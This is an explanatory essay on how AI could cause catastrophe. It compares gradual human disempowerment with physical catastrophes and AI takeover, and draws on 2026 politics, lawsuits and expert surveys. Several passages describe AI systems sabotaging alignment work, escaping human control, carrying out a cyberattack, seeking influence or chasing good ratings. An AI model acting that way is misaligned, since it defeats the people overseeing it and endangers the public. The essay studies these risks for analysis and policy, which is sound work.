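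In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson is optimistic for a more practical reason. A gradual loss of influence gives people years to study the problem while it is still small. They would also have much better AI to help them, and if everyone was losing influence, everyone would have a reason to act. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, may be too late to stop by the time it becomes obvious, and a powerful opponent will be working against anyone who tries. Davidson concludes that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

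Davidson also doubts that AI could remain *slightly* misaligned for long, as many versions of the gradual story require. Developers would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make their successors better. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows for an exception in which people learn how to make AI truthful and choose not to.

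Kulveit criticises responses of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). A shell game is a street trick in which someone hides a pea under one of three cups and keeps moving them. Kulveit thinks people do something similar with this problem, moving it from one system to another. A conversation might go round in the following circle:

- If people lose their wages, the state will tax AI and share the money.
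- If the state no longer needs its citizens, voters will keep it honest.
- If AI shapes what voters believe, people will steer culture through what they choose to buy.
- If people have no wages to spend, the state will tax AI and share the money.

Each answer relies on a system that may itself be losing its connection to people. Solving a problem in one system can also cause problems in another. A government that pays most people's incomes, for instance, has power over them that it lacked when it depended on their taxes. A government with enough power to protect culture from AI would also have more power over its people.

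Kulveit also complains that people leave the problem to future AI. Davidson's plan does partly depend on this. Even an excellent AI adviser could only recommend a solution, and the people gaining from the situation might ignore it.

However, the three systems might not all fail together, despite the circle. If one kept working for long enough, people could use it to repair the others. This is a reason to tax AI early, as Irwin and colleagues propose.

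Davidson's argument also assumes that people will pay attention to a slow problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts the opposite. In its scenario, governments rush to help whenever part of the economy visibly collapses but do not respond to the slow decline in people's economic role. Sahoo is even more pessimistic about culture, arguing that elections, boycotts and public consultations cannot protect people who no longer object to what is happening.

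### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested part of the loop. AI money reached politics. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds that supports light regulation. The network spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. About $8 million of this went towards defeating Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law, in a June primary.

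That victory drew such strong objections from OpenAI employees that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor said he would not give again. The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

AI companies do not all want the same policies. A rival network, Public First, spent more than $63 million to support candidates who favour stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of Public First's donations came from Anthropic. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These results are weak evidence of the networks' influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in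 safe seats.

Voters were much less divided than the donors. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. In an NBC exit poll cited in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The issue was "crucial" to the vote for Congress for 23% and a "major" factor for another 33%.

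Yet the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote. The two results can both be true, since voters can care about data centres but care more about the cost of living.

It is less clear that voters were defending their influence over society. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, did hear a wider complaint that the world was changing faster and slipping out of people's control.

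The binding local votes are effective resistance because they stop or delay particular buildings, though companies may still be able to build elsewhere. In Texas, public anger also changed state policy. Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted the state to be the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new permits for data centres. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.

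At the national level, the election has so far produced little beyond attention. Democrats won control of Congress, and several of them plan to investigate technology companies. But a new law must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. Companies that want to prevent regulation need to block a bill at only one of these stages.

### Lawsuits, a pause and a voluntary accord

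Some opponents of AI have gone to court instead. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health. The groups cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence.

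Governments have made similar requests. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. None of these cases had produced such an order by the time of the November article. For now the cases show that people are paying attention, though one successful case could restrict development more than all the local votes.

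After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added more safeguards. The pause shows that a leading company can stop training when it wants to. The timing alone does not show that the request caused the pause, so it does not show that the public can make a company stop.

The White House accord of 29 September came closer to a lasting change. Six companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

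In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and no date requires the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord might become effective if Congress turned it into law, a possibility its text mentions.

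Even then, it would do little about a gradual loss of influence, because its controls cover dangerous abilities and unexpected model behavior. A model could pass every check and still replace a ministry's staff at the minister's request.

By Jedlička's test, 2026 did not bring a social singularity, because public reactions did not clearly redirect the development of the most advanced AI. But the reaction was larger than the gradual scenarios suggest and came while unemployment was still low, which supports Davidson's expectation that people will respond. People reacted most strongly to AI's visible physical infrastructure, which gives some support to the worry about attention.

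### When resistance to a technology has worked

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as the Luddites broke the machines that threatened their trades. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. The movement collapsed, and the machines spread. Unions were illegal and few workers could vote, so the Luddites had almost no lawful way to bargain. Mill owners could find other people to run the machines, and an owner who gave in would have had to compete with others who kept using the machines.

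American film and television writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, after their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for nearly five months over pay and AI. Under the resulting contract, AI could not count as a writer, studios could not force writers to use it, and studios had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated.

Several conditions helped the writers. Studios still needed them, and almost all the writers stopped work together. They asked for rules on how studios used AI, which studios could accept more easily than a ban. The agreement also covered all the major studios, so none of them lost business to a rival by signing. But the contract lasted only until 2026, and writers will keep their protections only as long as they can renew them through bargaining.

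The writers had leverage mainly because studios needed their work, and advanced AI would remove that need. The votes on data centres give people leverage because companies need land, water, electricity and permission to build. People could keep this leverage after their labour had lost its value, provided that governments continued to respect the results of local votes.

Resistance that fails to stop a technology can still bring political change. The Swing rioters did not save farm labourers from mechanisation in the long run, but they probably helped get the Reform Act of 1832 through Parliament.

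### Measuring a loss of influence early

People can respond to a gradual change only if they can detect it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence separately in each system. Every measure they suggest could mislead on its own.

| Area | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, counted apart from labour and capital | The money may still reach people through taxes or shares |
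| Economy | The share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision | Managers may sign decisions that they have not examined |
| State | How complex new laws are, and how much courts, ministries and security forces use AI | Laws can become more complex for other reasons |
| Culture | The share of popular works that come mainly from people, and how many people have close relationships with AI | People may simply prefer what AI makes |

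Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how losses spread, for example whether greater use of AI in lobbying leads to laws that favour more automation. A rise in several measures at once would be more worrying than a large rise in one.

Researchers could also regularly repeat Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, using comparable samples, to see whether more people were acting against their own values on an AI's advice. According to Sharma and colleagues, this could affect whole societies if teams of people and AI produced work that did not reflect the people's values, yet outcompeted people who work alone. Important work would then move further from what people want, even though people were still taking part in it.

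Nobody knows how much influence people can lose before they can no longer recover it. Waiting for a clear answer would be risky, so a government could decide in advance what would make it act. For instance, it might commit to a parliamentary vote on new AI taxes if the labour share fell by five percentage points within three years. Such a commitment would force politicians to discuss a slow change they might otherwise ignore, though it would not guarantee a good response.

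Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, argues in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that measurement is not enough without action. She recommends "strategic friction", which means requiring a person to take part at chosen steps even if AI could do the work alone. For example, planning officers could be required to decide 5% of applications without AI. A company that added such steps would be slower than a rival that automated everything, so the practice would probably need a rule that applied to both.

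## Which pathways do researchers find most plausible, and why?

Rules that require a person's involvement could slow a gradual loss of human influence, but they would do little against an engineered virus or an AI system that could ignore them. Researchers disagree widely about how likely each danger is, which partly determines how much effort it deserves.

### Why physical catastrophe might come first

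Social pathways depend on customers, employers, voters and officials, who all take time to change, but a sufficiently capable AI system might not need any of them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that conflict with a superintelligence is nearly inevitable, and that it would defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs defeat the best human players. As Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they see loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI.

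The chess comparison shows how someone could be confident of the result without knowing how it would come about. A person playing against a strong program can be fairly sure of losing but cannot say which moves will beat them. The comparison is weaker on the starting position, because chess players begin with equal pieces, whereas an AI system would begin in a world where people own the weapons, factories and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overcome this disadvantage, and describe scenarios in which a system that exists only on computers kills everyone.

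A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Social change matters most to the third question. A society that ordinary AI had made richer and better at cooperating might agree not to build the dangerous system, while a society in turmoil might rush to build it.

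A physical catastrophe does not require superintelligence, because a small group with a deadly enough virus could kill a huge number of people before most institutions had time to react. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Attackers would still need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how many attackers that requirement would stop.

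Bengio and colleagues also wrote that, to escape human control, an AI system would need the right abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. They judged that the AI of 2025 lacked the abilities, partly because agents could not work alone for long enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated this judgement in August 2026. But by then AI agents had carried out the cyberattack on Hugging Face, so the margin of safety seems to be shrinking quickly.

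Social pressures partly shape the environment in which an AI system operates. A company may connect AI to a power grid or let it move money because rivals do the same and stricter limits would slow the company down. A sudden AI takeover could therefore depend on years of ordinary business decisions, though less so if the system could break into whatever it needed.

### Why social pathways might matter more

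Social pathways require far fewer things to go wrong. Ordinary competition could be enough, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, even if no AI system is hostile, no single safeguard fails and nobody invents a weapon.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might look to the people involved. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, and a politician with AI advisers wins an election. Neither the firm's leaders nor the politician feel they have lost any power. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right to overrule the AI, but doing so has become very expensive.

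Some early steps toward a permanent loss of human influence have already happened. For example, companies are hiring fewer junior staff because of AI, whereas no AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control. But the early steps are also the easiest to believe, and a drop in junior hiring is far from humanity losing its influence for good. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the later stages is very uncertain.

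Extinction is also harder to cause than it may seem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different conditions, so some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every group of survivors would die out. A peaceful loss of control requires no deaths, but anyone who predicts one has to explain why people could never reverse it.

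*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the reasoning of optimists and pessimists about AI risk, and both groups worried about what people would do with AI. Eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so any danger to civilisation comes from people who misuse it. Seven on the pessimistic side feared that a few organisations or states would use AI to control entire populations. The two groups disagreed about whether AI could also become dangerous by itself.

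### Does gradual disempowerment depend on another risk?

The most developed objection to gradual disempowerment accepts that AI could transform society, but denies that this adds a major new danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. He has heard no version that does all of the following:

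- It does not rely crucially on misalignment.
- It leaves every human without power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies.
- It is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup.

This is why he considers total disempowerment with alignment solved much less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He still finds gradual disempowerment useful for understanding how competition could make those two risks worse.

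Davidson also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He argues that keeping humans in charge once aligned AI is more competent would be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison assumes that people could tell whether the AI was aligned, and being less competent would not protect them if it wasn't.

The version Davidson takes most seriously requires AI that is misaligned enough to neglect people's interests, but not enough to seize power. He doubts this would last, since AI researchers would either improve alignment or sabotage the work. A third possibility is that AI does whatever earns it a good rating, without trying to help or deceive. People might then notice the problem and fix it, or accidentally create a power-seeking system while trying. Davidson concedes that alignment could also keep getting harder as AI becomes more capable, so that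 even millions of AI researchers would never fully solve it.

He also describes an obstacle to the cooperation he expects between leaders. Suppose two countries want to agree to slow down, and each asks its AI to check that the other's AI will keep the agreement. A proper check would require inspecting the other side's training data and code. Neither country would allow this, because the inspecting AI might leak the country's secrets. So each AI would have to be proven trustworthy before it could check the other.

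### Whom would AI be aligned to?

Kulveit replied that Davidson's objection depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection. But Kulveit thinks it would not if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

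Kulveit's main example is a government's AI. If it serves the American state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposes, with no person holding real power. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Kulveit thinks that the people at the top of large institutions often serve them more than they control them. For instance, a chief executive who stopped pursuing profit would probably soon lose the job.

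Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. The reason may be that institutions often reward something other than their formal goals, as when the police in Christiano's scenario keep reported crime down by suppressing complaints. But Kulveit's example leaves out a middle option in which courts, a legislature and a president each have the power to correct the AI, much as they share power over human officials today.

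David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, called misalignment "an extremely weak condition" because he considers current AI systems misaligned already. He thinks that even if researchers solved alignment, companies under pressure from rivals might keep using misaligned AI if aligned AI were slower or less capable.

Krueger also doubts that leaders would protect their own long-term power. A leader might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left their AI free to do as it pleased after that. Others would have to accept similar deals to keep up. Leaders who wanted to stop this together would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no division they all consider fair.

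Davidson answered that stories like these describe pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, so they fit his original claim. The disagreement is therefore partly about labels, but it has practical consequences. If the main obstacle is technical, better alignment research removes most of the danger. If Krueger is right about competition, governments would also need rules that stop companies from choosing cheaper, less aligned systems. Krueger also pointed out that gradual disempowerment can deserve attention even if it is less likely than an AI takeover. Davidson accepted this and softened his summary.

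Other readers suggested that the two dangers could combine, with a social change making a technical failure much more dangerous. Even terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their citizens, and one reason may be that they needed people to work. Fairly serious misalignment might therefore be survivable while people are economically indispensable, but could be disastrous once they are not.

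### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance to take a survey on how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had already caused such a catastrophe and divided 100% probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else.

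| Scenario | What happens | Social or physical? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Mainly an abrupt takeover |
| Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically | Begins socially, may end violently |
| Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Mainly social |
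| War | AI makes a war between humans worse or more likely | Mainly physical |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Could be either |

Respondents did not clearly favor any one scenario. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. But individual respondents disagreed strongly. About two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also not very confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (certainty).

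In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of the classic scenario, in which one superintelligent system takes over, since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest they may have come to expect another catastrophe first. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents also worried slightly more about risks related to their own work. People in policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technology to the difficulty of controlling what AI pursues.

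The survey's categories make it hard to compare social and physical pathways. Part 1 counted only if neither the "Superintelligence" scenario nor Part 2 occurred. If people slowly lost control and influence-seeking AI later took over by force, respondents had to exclude the case from Part 1, even if the slow loss had made the takeover possible. The misuse category could include either a terrorist's virus or a dictator's permanent surveillance state. The survey also had no separate category for a few people gaining power through AI, which has since become a major concern.

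Even the meaning of "due to AI" was unclear, because the definition included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. This technically covered a nuclear war that better AI would have prevented, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Clarke and colleagues accepted the criticism and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

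### Later rankings

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews conducted when GPT-4 was a leading model, misaligned AI takeover was the most common scenario for an existential disaster. Some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind this scenario and pointed instead to instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that power concentration ranked close to weapons. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The table shows results for some of the highest-ranked risks.

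| Risk | If nobody adds new safeguards (95% confidence interval) | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The ranges overlap so much that the order could easily change. The experts also gave inequality and unemployment an 11% risk even with safeguards, compared with 9% for AI misalignment. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% included power centralisation.

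These high numbers partly reflect a low threshold. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society such as permanent authoritarian rule worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that security disasters may be easier to imagine than gradual social change, which could push estimates for the two in different directions. Most experts rated only risks in their own fields, and people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their colleagues.

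In February 2026, a more concerned group of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question combined the two outcomes, so the answer does not show which they considered more likely. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

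The group had clearer views about where to direct more effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to take power, while the average answer on misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less work. This does not mean they considered misalignment less likely, since someone could see it as the greatest danger and still think that other dangers had too few researchers. A critic objected that the organisers had selected people with similar views and given them essays that promoted work on human takeovers.

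The harm from an AI takeover would depend heavily on what happens after AI gains control. In a discussion of these results, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would kill about half of living people on average and have a 25% chance of leading to extinction within 300 years. Together, these estimates imply that some people would probably survive a takeover, and that the chance of a takeover that ends in extinction is roughly 9%.

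### Breaking an estimate into steps

Estimating each step separately can make such guesses easier to examine. In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki trace how each kind of catastrophe could happen and which barriers could stop it. They deliberately give no probability of extinction. The numbers below are invented to illustrate a simplified version of their structure. Each percentage assumes the earlier steps in the same pathway have happened.

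| Pathway | Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | AI contributes to a serious hazard, such as an engineered virus | 50% | 50% |
| Physical | The harm spreads widely | 40% | 20% |
| Physical | Attempts to stop it fail, and it becomes a global catastrophe | 30% | 6% |
| Physical | Humanity never recovers | 10% | 0.6% |
| Social | People transfer important authority to AI | 80% | 80% |
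| Social | People lose meaningful influence | 30% | 24% |
| Social | They permanently lose every realistic way to regain it | 20% | 4.8% |

The same beliefs about the world can rank either pathway first, depending on which outcomes are counted. If only permanent outcomes count, the social pathway is eight times as likely as the physical one. Comparing permanent disempowerment with any global catastrophe, including those from which humanity recovers, puts the physical pathway first, at 6% against 4.8%.

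Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree with the table's 10% chance that humanity never recovers from a physical catastrophe, because a hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, might plan against the survivors. If that chance were 80%, the physical pathway would also have a 4.8% chance of reaching a permanent outcome. Much of the dispute between the two sides could therefore be about the chance of recovery rather than how often things go wrong.

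An estimate like this can still be badly wrong if it leaves out a pathway or treats steps as independent when they share a cause. For instance, a government that cannot monitor AI might be worse at both stopping a virus and taking back authority. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one essential step makes that pathway less likely but does not show how much total risk has fallen, because harm could still come through another pathway.

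### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Published categories often overlap. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a malfunction and put damage to human autonomy under systemic risks. The Singapore Consensus counts a gradual rise in AI's economic, cultural and political influence as one way to lose control. A person who worries about gradual disempowerment could therefore appear to be worried about either "loss of control" or "systemic risk", depending on whose categories a survey used. In the Delphi study, AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

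In forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the 21% that the Delphi experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks. But the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, and in one of them it had to kill 800 million people. The types of expert also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects real disagreement about the danger.

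Some estimates, including the 2020 survey's medians of 10–12.5%, are the probability of a scenario given that a catastrophe has already happened. The same researchers put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at a median of about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians gives each scenario a chance of only about 1%, as a rough estimate. The original 10–12.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the 21% from the Delphi study, which is the chance of a catastrophe happening.

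Even if everyone uses the same definitions, mixed causes make it hard to say how many catastrophes are physical and how many are social. Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, ten end in catastrophe. Three of the ten have only physical causes, two have only social causes, and five begin with a social breakdown and end in war. Sorting them by how they end gives eight physical catastrophes and two social ones, while sorting them by how they begin gives three physical and seven social. Preventing the physical causes would avert eight of the ten, and preventing the social causes would avert seven. These add up to more than ten because either one would avert the five mixed cases.
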